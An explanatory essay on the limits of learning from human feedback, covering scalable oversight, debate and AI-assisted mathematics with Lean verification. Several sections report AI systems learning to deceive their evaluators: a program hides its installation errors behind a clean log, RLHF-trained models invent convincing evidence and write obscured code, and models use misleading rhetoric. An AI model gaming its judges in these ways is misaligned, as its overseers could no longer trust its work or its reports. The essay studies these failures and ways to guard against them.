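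Their main example is a program that installs software. It first installs a driver, which is worth 1 point. It can then stop or try to install a second package called CUDA, which brings the total to 11 if it succeeds and −4 if it fails. The program can also suppress error messages, but a hidden failure is worse for the user and brings the total to −5. The judge sees only a log of messages. If the log mentions only the driver, the program either stopped there (1 point) or hid a failure (−5).

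If she thinks these equally likely, the silent log looks worth −2 to her, better than the −4 of an error message. If CUDA installs successfully half the time, hiding errors looks worth (11 − 2) / 2 = 4.5 but is really worth (11 − 5) / 2 = 3. Reporting errors both looks and is worth (11 − 4) / 2 = 3.5. Training therefore picks the program that hides its errors. This is deceptive inflation, with an average overestimation of 1.5.

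A more suspicious judge would prevent this. With these numbers, she would have to believe that more than five in six silent logs mean a hidden failure. But suspicion can also do harm. Suppose CUDA installs only one time in ten, so the program should stop after the driver, and the judge is 90 per cent sure that a silent log means a hidden failure.

| What the program does | True value, even chance of success | Apparent value | True value, one chance in ten | Apparent value |
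|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stops after the driver | 1.0 | −2.0 | 1.0 | −4.4 |
| Tries CUDA, reports errors | 3.5 | 3.5 | −2.5 | −2.5 |
| Tries CUDA, hides errors | 3.0 | 4.5 | −3.4 | −2.9 |

Training now picks a program that tries CUDA and reports its errors, although the attempt usually fails. Stopping would be better, but to this judge it looks like a cover-up. Giving up real value to avoid a bad impression in this way is called overjustification. Lang and colleagues compare the program to a doctoral student who spends the whole weekly meeting proving how hard he has worked instead of discussing what to do next. A robot hand might similarly learn to wave every object in front of the camera before putting it down.

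Sometimes no way of judging works. Lang and colleagues describe a choice of three actions in which the best and a second look identical, but the best occasionally slips and produces the visibly different result of the third. Training never picks the best action. If the judge favours the shared appearance, it picks the second action, which produces that appearance every time, and if she favours the other appearance, it picks the third.

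### When the true reward can be recovered

These failures arise partly because the learning algorithm assumes that the judge sees everything. An engineer could instead give it a correct description of what she sees and what she believes on seeing it. With unlimited comparisons, her answers then determine the total reward of every run, apart from a constant that makes no difference, exactly when

ker **B** ∩ im **Γ** = {0}.

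**Γ** converts a reward for each situation into a total for each run, and **B** converts those totals into the judge's expectation for each thing she might observe. Under the condition, any change to the rewards that alters the totals also alters at least one of her expectations.

The CUDA example fails this test. A successful installation produces the same log whether or not the program was suppressing errors. If the judge thinks the two cases equally likely, adding 5 points to the reward for success with suppressed errors and subtracting 5 from the reward for success without suppression leaves her expectation at 11 and her answers unchanged. The algorithm may therefore learn a reward that encourages the program to suppress errors. The same problem arises when a real and a false grasp always give the same picture, because her answers depend only on an average of their values.

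Random noise in the picture does less harm than a blocked view. If different situations still produce different patterns of observations, and the judge weighs the possibilities correctly, enough comparisons will reveal the true reward. Small mistakes in the engineer's description of the judge's beliefs cause only small errors, as long as the patterns still differ.

Lang and colleagues tried the correction on four small software problems with a simulated judge. The ordinary method chose a wrong policy in all four, and the corrected one chose the best policy in three, though Lang and colleagues attribute one of those successes to luck. Using the correction with people would be much harder because nobody has a complete list of beliefs about every possible situation. The researchers suggest instead describing what people expect about the few features that matter to them.

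### Judges with too little time

A judge can also miss things because she is in a hurry. *Mitigating Agentic Deception via Evaluation-Side Partially Observable Games* (2026) applies the same kind of model to evaluators who lack the time or capacity to assess a machine's whole run.

*Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF* (Wen, Zhong and colleagues, 2024) tested people who had to judge a model's work in limited time. RLHF, or reinforcement learning from human feedback, is the backflip method applied to text. One language model answered questions about long passages and argued for its answers. Thirty-five evaluators could consult the passage but had only three minutes for each question, and most people would need about fifteen minutes to read the passage in full. Another model wrote short programs, which ten students could run and test for up to ten minutes. The evaluators judged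 the models' answers to 250 problems of each kind, from before and after RLHF training, without knowing which version of the model had produced them.

The researchers tried two reward models for the question-answering model. One learned from people's judgements of similar answers, and the other from comparisons on Chatbot Arena, a website where users choose between the answers of two language models. The researchers had too few human judgements of programs, so they rewarded any program that passed the two easiest tests. This imitated the students, who typically wrote two or three simple tests.

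| Task and source of the reward | Rise in approval (percentage points) | Wrong answers accepted before training | After training |
|---|---|---|---|
| Questions, judgements of similar answers | 6.0 | 41.0% | 65.1% |
| Questions, Chatbot Arena | 9.4 | 46.7% | 70.2% |
| Programs, two easiest tests | 14.3 | 29.6% | 47.9% |

Training hardly made the models more accurate, but people approved of them more and accepted many more wrong answers. The evaluators were no lazier, and the students spent slightly longer on the trained model's programs. The trained question-answering model invented more convincing evidence. The trained programming model wrote tangled code that was hard to read, so the students relied on their tests. One of its programs passed every test the evaluator wrote but only 27 per cent of the official ones, whereas the untrained model's program for the same problem passed 58 per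 cent of the official tests. When Wen and colleagues rewarded correctness itself, the models misled people far less often.

These figures are now in doubt. In 2026 Chandna, Fluri and Carroll, in *Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF' valid?*, reviewed the code and reported major bugs that made the training unrealistic and especially prone to reward hacking. They corrected and reran one of the experiments and found no support for the original claim. They did not rerun the others, so the size of the effect in a sound experiment remains unknown. Lang and colleagues' argument, which does not depend on the original study, shows that the incentive exists but not how strongly a given machine will respond to it.

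*Machine Bullshit* (2025) reports a similar pattern. In its marketplace test, RLHF raised the share of a language model's answers that received the top rating to more than 80 per cent. The model also used more empty rhetoric and evasive wording, and made more unverified claims and more statements that were literally true but misleading.

### Giving the judge more to go on

A second camera at right angles to the first would have prevented the false grasp. To seem to hold the object in both pictures, the hand has to be on both lines of sight, which cross only at the object. The judge could then tell where the hand is, and adding a camera to a simulator takes almost no work. But no camera can show the inside of a closed fist or how hard it squeezes.

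Touch sensors can measure the squeeze, if the judge learns to read them. But a hand pressing its fingers together or against the table may produce the same reading, so she also has to check the sensor data against the video.

Longer clips help when the hidden fact has visible consequences. If the clip continues until the hand rises, judges can see that a false grasp has left the object on the table. Longer clips also give context, which judges of the Atari game Qbert may have lacked. But some consequences, such as a worn gear, would take months to appear, which is too long for a clip.

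Letting the judge answer that she cannot tell is only a partial safeguard. The 2017 method discards such answers, so they neither raise nor lower the value of an unclear attempt, which the reward model has to estimate from other clips. The judge also has to notice that she is missing something. OpenAI's judges apparently believed they were seeing a grasp, and Wen and colleagues' evaluators more often said they were completely certain of wrong answers after the model was trained. Instructing judges to rank an unclear attempt below a clear success would encourage the robot to keep its hand in view, at the risk of some overjustification.

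Checking outcomes goes further, because it replaces the judge's impression with a fact. A program can lift the object, shake it and record whether it falls. This test settles nearly everything about a grasp, so it can serve as the reward, and nobody needs to compare clips, except perhaps for style. Checks can also miss failures, as the programs that passed only the easy tests show.

In *RLHS* (2025), a method for training language models, evaluators give feedback only after seeing a simulation of what the model's advice leads to. In a marketplace study with people, participants were slightly more satisfied at first with the model trained on immediate feedback. The model trained on hindsight feedback did better on a separate benchmark that measures made-up facts and flattery, among other things. Evaluators still can't judge consequences that the simulation leaves out, and these may include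 the one that matters.

It is often impractical to inspect every attempt completely. Lang and colleagues suggest combining a few thorough inspections with many quick judgements, and letting the judge question the machine about what she could not see. Nobody yet knows how to make sure that the answers are true.

### What a demonstrator cannot get wrong

A person who guides a robot's fingers around a real bottle and lifts it does not have this problem. If the grip is too weak, the bottle stays on the table or falls, whatever the camera shows or she believes, so a recording that ends with the bottle in the air contains a grasp that worked. The same is true when she controls the hand remotely. She may crush a paper cup because she cannot feel it, but she cannot lift it just by placing the hand in front of it.

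The recording can still leave out what made the grasp work, such as the fingertip forces in KineDex. But this gap is easy to notice, because the robot drops the bottle when it tries the task. The protection also depends on using a real object, or a simulated one that obeys the same physics. Someone who mimes a grasp in an empty glove can be as wrong about it as a judge watching a video.

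## Tasks that no person can perform

Nobody can demonstrate a proof that no mathematician has found, and a machine seems unlikely to find one by copying people. Ibarz and colleagues write in their Atari paper that a policy that copies an expert well can match him, but that with imitation it is "impossible to significantly exceed human performance".

The claim follows from what behavioural cloning minimises:

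loss = −Σ log P(demonstrator's action | situation).

The loss depends only on how likely the policy is to do what the demonstrator did, so it penalizes actions better than the demonstrator's as much as worse ones.

### Go without human games

In the board game Go, two players take turns placing stones, and the one who controls more of the board wins. In *Mastering the Game of Go without Human Knowledge* (2017), Silver, Schrittwieser and colleagues at DeepMind trained a program called AlphaGo Zero without using any human games.

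Its neural network receives a position and returns a probability *p* for each move and an estimate *v* of who will win, from −1 to 1. Before each move, the program uses the network to explore possible continuations, 1,600 times in all. This search produces a second set of move probabilities, π, which is usually better than the network's first guess because it takes later moves into account. The program plays whole games against itself, records the result *z* as 1 for a win and −1 for a loss, and adjusts the network to reduce

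loss = (*z* − *v*)² − Σ π log *p*,

plus a small penalty on large weights. The second term is imitation, but the network imitates its own search. A better network makes the next search better, so the demonstrator improves along with the learner.

For comparison, the researchers trained a network of the same design on people's games from an online Go server and gave it the same kind of search. This network correctly predicted about 54 per cent of professionals' moves, compared with 49 per cent for the self-taught network after three days. But the self-taught program beat it within the first day of training. After three days and 4.9 million games, the self-taught program won all 100 games against the version of AlphaGo that had defeated the champion Lee Sedol in 2016. That version had learned first from human games and then by playing itself.

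A larger AlphaGo Zero network, trained for 40 days, reached a rating of 5,185, compared with 3,739 for the version of AlphaGo that beat Lee. On this scale, a player who is *d* points ahead should win with probability 1 / (1 + 10^(−*d*/400)), so AlphaGo Zero would lose about one game in 4,000 to that earlier version.

The people on the server were mostly strong amateurs, and a network trained on better players might have done better. But a pure copy of these players would also have lacked the search, so the experiment probably makes imitation look more effective than it is. The experiment doesn't test learning from comparisons, because the rules of Go determine the winner, just as the finish line does in a drone race. The program didn't need people to demonstrate moves or judge its games.

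### When a copy beats the people it copied

A model that copies many people can outplay each of them. In *Transcendence*, Zhang, Zhu and colleagues (2024) trained networks to predict the next move in recorded chess games from the website Lichess, and found that they sometimes played better than anyone in their data. One model learned only from players rated up to 1,000 and another from players rated up to 1,300, and both reached about 1,500. A player rated 500 points above an opponent can expect to score roughly 95 per cent in games between them.

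The gain comes from how the model chooses its move. Its predictions describe a mixture of many players, and if it picks moves with exactly those probabilities, it plays at the mixture's average level, which cannot exceed that of the best player. Zhang and colleagues instead sampled at a low temperature τ, which means choosing each move with a probability proportional to

P(move)^(1/τ).

Suppose the players chose a good move 55 per cent of the time, one blunder 30 per cent of the time and another blunder 15 per cent of the time. At a sampling temperature of τ = 0.5, the model plays the good move 73 per cent of the time, and at τ = 0.1 it almost always does. Lowering the temperature in effect works like a vote among the players on every move. The stunt helicopter flew better than its pilot in a similar way, by leaving out errors that differed from one flight to the next.

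Voting likewise helps only if people make different mistakes. A third model, trained on games by players rated up to 1,500, did not surpass them, which the researchers attribute to less varied moves in its data. A vote also cannot select a move that nobody considered. The method can therefore recover only the best play already scattered through the recordings, which for players rated up to 1,500 is still far below a grandmaster's.

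*Extrapolating Beyond Suboptimal Demonstrations* (Brown, Goo and colleagues, 2019) presents T-REX, a method for training a machine to do better than the demonstrations it is given. T-REX starts with several recordings ranked from worst to best. It fits a reward model to the rankings, then trains a policy on that model, as in the backflip experiment. If three recorded runs cover one, two and three metres, the model may learn to reward distance and so give a high reward to six metres, which no recording shows. In tests on eight Atari games, with demonstrations from partly trained programs, T-REX beat the best demonstration in every game except Hero, often by a factor of more than two.

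In a second paper that year, Brown and colleagues removed the need for people to rank the demonstrations. Their D-REX method first trains a program to copy the demonstrations, then makes it play with more and more random actions. More randomness usually means worse play, so the method can rank the resulting games automatically.

Both methods work only if the difference between bad and mediocre attempts is a guide to good ones. It is for running, but ranked recordings of belly flops would teach a diver to hit the water less painfully, not to somersault. These methods also do more than copy, since the machine discovers new actions by trial and error. The claim of Ibarz and colleagues holds for a machine that copies one person, but for one that copies a crowd, it holds only with the word "significantly".

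### Summaries that people preferred to human ones

Most tasks have no rule that determines the winner. In *Learning to Summarize from Human Feedback* (2020), Stiennon, Ouyang and colleagues at OpenAI trained language models to summarise Reddit posts, which often include a short summary by the writer. One set of models learned to imitate those summaries. Another set started with the same training, then learned from people's comparisons of two summaries of the same post.

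The judges preferred a copying model's summaries to human-written ones 43 per cent of the time. For a model one tenth the size that had learned from comparisons, the figure was 61 per cent, and for a larger model trained with comparisons it was about 70 per cent. This last model's summaries tended to be longer, so they had room for more of the post. When the researchers corrected for length, its figure fell to about 65 per cent.

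The result therefore still holds after the correction, but the human summaries were written by Reddit users about their own posts, and they had no reason to work hard at it. Professional editors might have done better. The study shows that comparisons can make a model better than the examples it started from, on a task that people can also do.

Judging was far from unanimous. The hired judges agreed with the researchers 77 per cent of the time, and the researchers agreed with one another 73 per cent of the time. The reward model was also reliable only near the summaries it had learned from, so the training reward included a penalty for moving away from them:

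reward = predicted preference − β log [P(summary, new model) / P(summary, copying model)].

When the researchers made β too small, the predicted preference kept rising while people liked the summaries less.

### Tasks people can do, judge, or neither

People can demonstrate some tasks. They cannot perform others, such as the Hopper's backflip, but can recognise a good result. Some results are also harder to judge than others. A person can judge a summary of a Reddit post in seconds, but a summary of a thousand-page contract takes much longer. For the hardest tasks, people can neither demonstrate nor judge without help. *AI Safety via Debate* (Irving, Christiano and Amodei, 2018) and the reward-modelling paper by Leike and colleagues from the same year both propose that machines should provide this help.

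Irving and colleagues suggest having two machines argue for different answers while a person judges which has argued better, without having to settle the whole question herself. A chess novice cannot tell who is winning a difficult position, but if two strong players continue the game, she can see who gets checkmated. Suppose one machine claims that a proof of 1,024 lines is correct and a second says it contains a false step. If the second machine can repeatedly say which half of the remaining text contains the error, ten rounds reduce the dispute to one line, which is all the judge has to read.

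"AI safety via debate" compares what people can judge, with and without debate, to classes of problems in complexity theory. A judge limited to fast calculations can check solutions to problems in NP, the quick-to-check problems in Leike and colleagues' analogy. With two perfect debaters, the same judge could decide every problem in PSPACE, a class thought to be much larger, which includes working out who wins many games. Human judges don't work like fast algorithms, and real debaters make mistakes, so the theorem is a reason to try debate but doesn't show that it will work.

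Leike and colleagues propose training machines to help people with separate parts of the judgement. To judge a computer chip design, a person might use one helper to estimate the chip's speed, another its heat and a third its security. People would train each helper on their own judgements of a narrower task, using even simpler helpers if necessary. An error in a simple helper can spread to everything that relies on it.

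### Why judging might be easier, and where it is not

All of this assumes that judging is easier than doing. The best argument for that assumption is that doing a task often involves a search. For example, many people need a while to find two whole numbers greater than 1 whose product is 8,051, but checking that 83 × 97 = 8,051 takes one multiplication. A judge can also ignore the failed attempts and why they failed.

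Judging has less of an advantage over demonstrating when there is no compact result to check. A spectator deciding which of two grandmasters' moves is better has to foresee what follows from each, which is most of what a grandmaster does. A reviewer looking for a deliberately hidden security hole in a program may need to know more about attacks than the program's author.

Rejecting work is also easier than approving it, because a reader can reject a proof after finding one flaw but must rule out every flaw to approve it. Suppose half of all proofs of some kind contain an error, and a careful reader finds an error 70 per cent of the time when there is one. If she finds nothing, the chance that the proof is wrong falls only from 50 to 23 per cent. If a second reader also finds nothing, it falls to 8 per cent, as long as he tends to miss different errors. If both readers miss the same kind of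 error, the second reading adds little.

### Seven hundred manuscripts

Mathematicians met this difficulty on a large scale on 6 October 2026, when OpenAI published 722 manuscripts written by an unreleased model, in 372 groups of related results, according to IBTimes Australia's *OpenAI Releases 722 AI-Written Math Papers Claiming Hundreds of Breakthroughs*. OpenAI had given the model roughly 4,000 problems and published the results it considered significant. Infobae's *OpenAI publica 700 trabajos matemáticos de IA entre errores y cuestionamientos* (2026) reports that about 42 per cent of the main results came with a proof that a computer can check. Readers have to check the rest themselves, and OpenAI acknowledged that there might be errors.

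The next day OpenAI withdrew three manuscripts because of a wrong sign. Retraction Watch's *OpenAI withdraws three preprints a day after releasing 722 manuscripts* (2026) explains that the mistake invalidated an argument in one and a construction that the other two relied on. OpenAI also revised 14 others, repairing proofs and correcting claims. Fakti.bg's *OpenAI publishes 722 papers on 372 math problems* credits an internal audit with finding the sign error, while Scientific American, as Infobae relays it, credits outside experts.

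Three withdrawals out of 722 is 0.4 per cent, but that counts only the errors found within a day. Andrew Sutherland, a mathematician at MIT, expects most of the results to be right or repairable and some proofs to contain errors, possibly serious ones. Kevin Buzzard of Imperial College London looked at thirty manuscripts in his field, number theory. According to Infobae's *Un error obliga a OpenAI a retirar tres estudios matemáticos* (2026), he found seven of them relevant, and only one of those had a computer-checked proof.

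Many of the manuscripts are hard to judge at all. In Information Age's *Why OpenAI's latest results left mathematicians in shock* (2026), a mathematician describes a senior colleague who tried to read the solution to one of his favourite problems and found it so unintelligible that, as a journal editor, he would have thrown it away. Another number theorist, Dongryul Kim, works on a subject that one of the proofs would simplify. He doubts that anyone understands that proof even now, and nobody has verified it yet, according to 72news.ru's *FT* (2026), which relays the Financial Times. If specialists have this much trouble, a judge hired to compare two such manuscripts would be guessing.

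A judge also has to know whether a result is new. In October 2025, an OpenAI manager announced that the company's GPT-5 model had solved ten open problems from a list of questions by the mathematician Paul Erdős. Thomas Bloom, who runs the list, pointed out that "open" there meant only that he did not know of a solution. The model had found published answers that he had missed, according to The Decoder's *Leading OpenAI researcher announced a GPT-5 math breakthrough that never happened*. Finding them was useful, but the people announcing the result had mistaken existing answers for new ones.

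### Letting a computer check the proof

Lean is a programming language for writing proofs in which every step follows from earlier ones by fixed rules. A small program, the kernel, checks each step. It can do this without understanding why the proof works, and it is as reliable at the end of a long proof as at the start. If the kernel accepts a proof, people only need to check that the theorem in the file is the one they care about.

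That question can be tricky because Lean's definitions sometimes differ from ordinary usage. For example, subtracting 5 from 3 as natural numbers in Lean gives 0. A careless translation can turn a hard conjecture into a different, trivial statement, and the kernel will correctly accept a proof of that statement.

The largest test so far came in November 2026, when Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, released a proof of the Riemann hypothesis made with the company's model Claude. The hypothesis concerns the distribution of prime numbers and had been open since 1859. The proof's Lean file has 17 million lines, so a person reading one line a second for forty hours a week would need more than two years to finish it.

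Volunteers confirmed the 17-million-line proof of the Riemann Hypothesis in a day, and the Lean and Mathlib communities' *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026) describes their checks. Experts had already vetted the statement of the hypothesis in Mathlib, Lean's shared library of mathematics. Dozens of people compiled the proof without errors. Two independent tools confirmed that the theorem it proved was exactly Mathlib's statement. Several checkers, written by different people in different programming languages, then accepted the proof. People therefore had to judge only a short statement, and programs checked everything else.

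IBTimes Australia's *Claude-Assisted Proof of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026) reports the Oxford mathematician James Maynard's observation that nobody yet fully understands the argument. Mint's *Two separate maths groups confirm Anthropic's Levent Alpöge solved the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026) reports that Alpöge himself wrote that he was presenting it "before having mastered a massive neighbourhood around its mathematics". Even the person closest to the work could not have demonstrated it or judged it alone.

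A checked Lean file does not guarantee that the accompanying paper is right. In September 2026, OpenAI published a solution to the Navier–Stokes problem, a famous question about the equations of fluid flow, with a Lean proof. A team led by Anders Hansen at Cambridge found that the Lean proof does not match the written one. According to Hindustan Times' *OpenAI's approach to mathematics does not add up*, Hansen thinks the Lean code probably does solve the problem, but by a different argument from the paper's. This means that no computer has checked the argument in the paper.

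The same article describes a 1,147-page proof from OpenAI about the existence of Yang–Mills theory, part of the mathematics behind particle physics. A committee of five physicists is withholding the proof because they "would like to be convinced that it is correct" first, so outsiders cannot yet assess it.

When the proof checker Lean can check an answer, it can also supply the reward in training. Google DeepMind's AlphaProof learned by attempting millions of statements and being rewarded for proofs that Lean accepted. In 2024, together with a geometry program, it reached the silver-medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad. As in Go, fixed rules determine whether an attempt succeeded, so nobody has to compare two attempts. But people still choose which theorems are worth proving, and no such program can check whether a summary is fair or a chip design is sensible.

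### Judges with assistants

Machines can also help where a person still has to judge. On the day Alpöge announced his proof, Ravi Vakil, president of the American Mathematical Society, posted Alessandro Masullo's proof of a more general hypothesis, written without AI. The mathematician Brian Conrad had been checking it for months and had so far thought well of it. Within eight hours, several mathematicians reported errors they had found with the help of AI models, according to *Гипотезу Римана попытались доказать дважды с публикациями в один день* (2026). The proof also gained many new readers when it was posted, so the models may not fully explain why the errors were found.

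In *LLM Critics Help Catch LLM Bugs* (2024), McAleese, Pokorny and colleagues at OpenAI trained a model to criticise computer code. On code with naturally occurring errors, judges preferred its criticisms to those of paid human reviewers 63 per cent of the time. The model also reported bugs that did not exist. People who worked with it found about as many real bugs as the model alone and raised fewer false alarms.

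Irving and colleagues tested debate with a program as judge. The program had to recognise a handwritten digit from six pixels of the image. It was right 59.4 per cent of the time when the pixels were random, and 88.9 per cent when two debaters who saw the whole image chose them. In *Debating with More Persuasive LLMs Leads to More Truthful Answers* (2024), Khan, Hughes and colleagues had people answer questions about a story they could not read, while two language models that could read it argued for opposite answers. The people were right 88 per cent of the time, and 60 per cent without help.

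A debater can help a judge who lacks information by quoting it, but a judge who lacks skill is harder to help. Kenton, Siegel and colleagues (2024) used weaker language models to judge stronger ones. They found that the judges did better with debate than on their own when only the debaters had read the text in question. The results were mixed on mathematics, coding and other tasks where judges and debaters had the same information.

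More recent studies support this. In 2025 Rahman, Issaka and colleagues asked people to judge disputed claims about COVID-19, and those who heard two opposing AI advisers were about 10 per cent more accurate than those who heard one. Part of the benefit may have come from having a second adviser to object, since a single adviser could be arguing for the wrong side. *Scaling Laws for Scalable Oversight* (Engels, Baek and colleagues, 2025) estimated how often a weaker language model could supervise a stronger one through a chain of intermediate models. When the weaker and stronger models were 400 rating points apart, supervision succeeded 52 per cent of the time in debate, but only 10 per cent of the time when the supervisor had to find a backdoor hidden in code. The rates fell further as the gap grew.

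Debate can also fail on long arguments. A dishonest debater may present hundreds of plausible steps, one of which must be wrong. If neither side can tell which, the honest debater has no particular step to challenge, and the halving procedure never starts. In 2025 Brown-Cohen, Irving and Piliouras proposed a form of debate in which one side breaks the question into parts and the other estimates how likely each part is to be true. They proved that honest play can win under certain conditions, including that the correct answer does not depend on tiny differences in those estimates.
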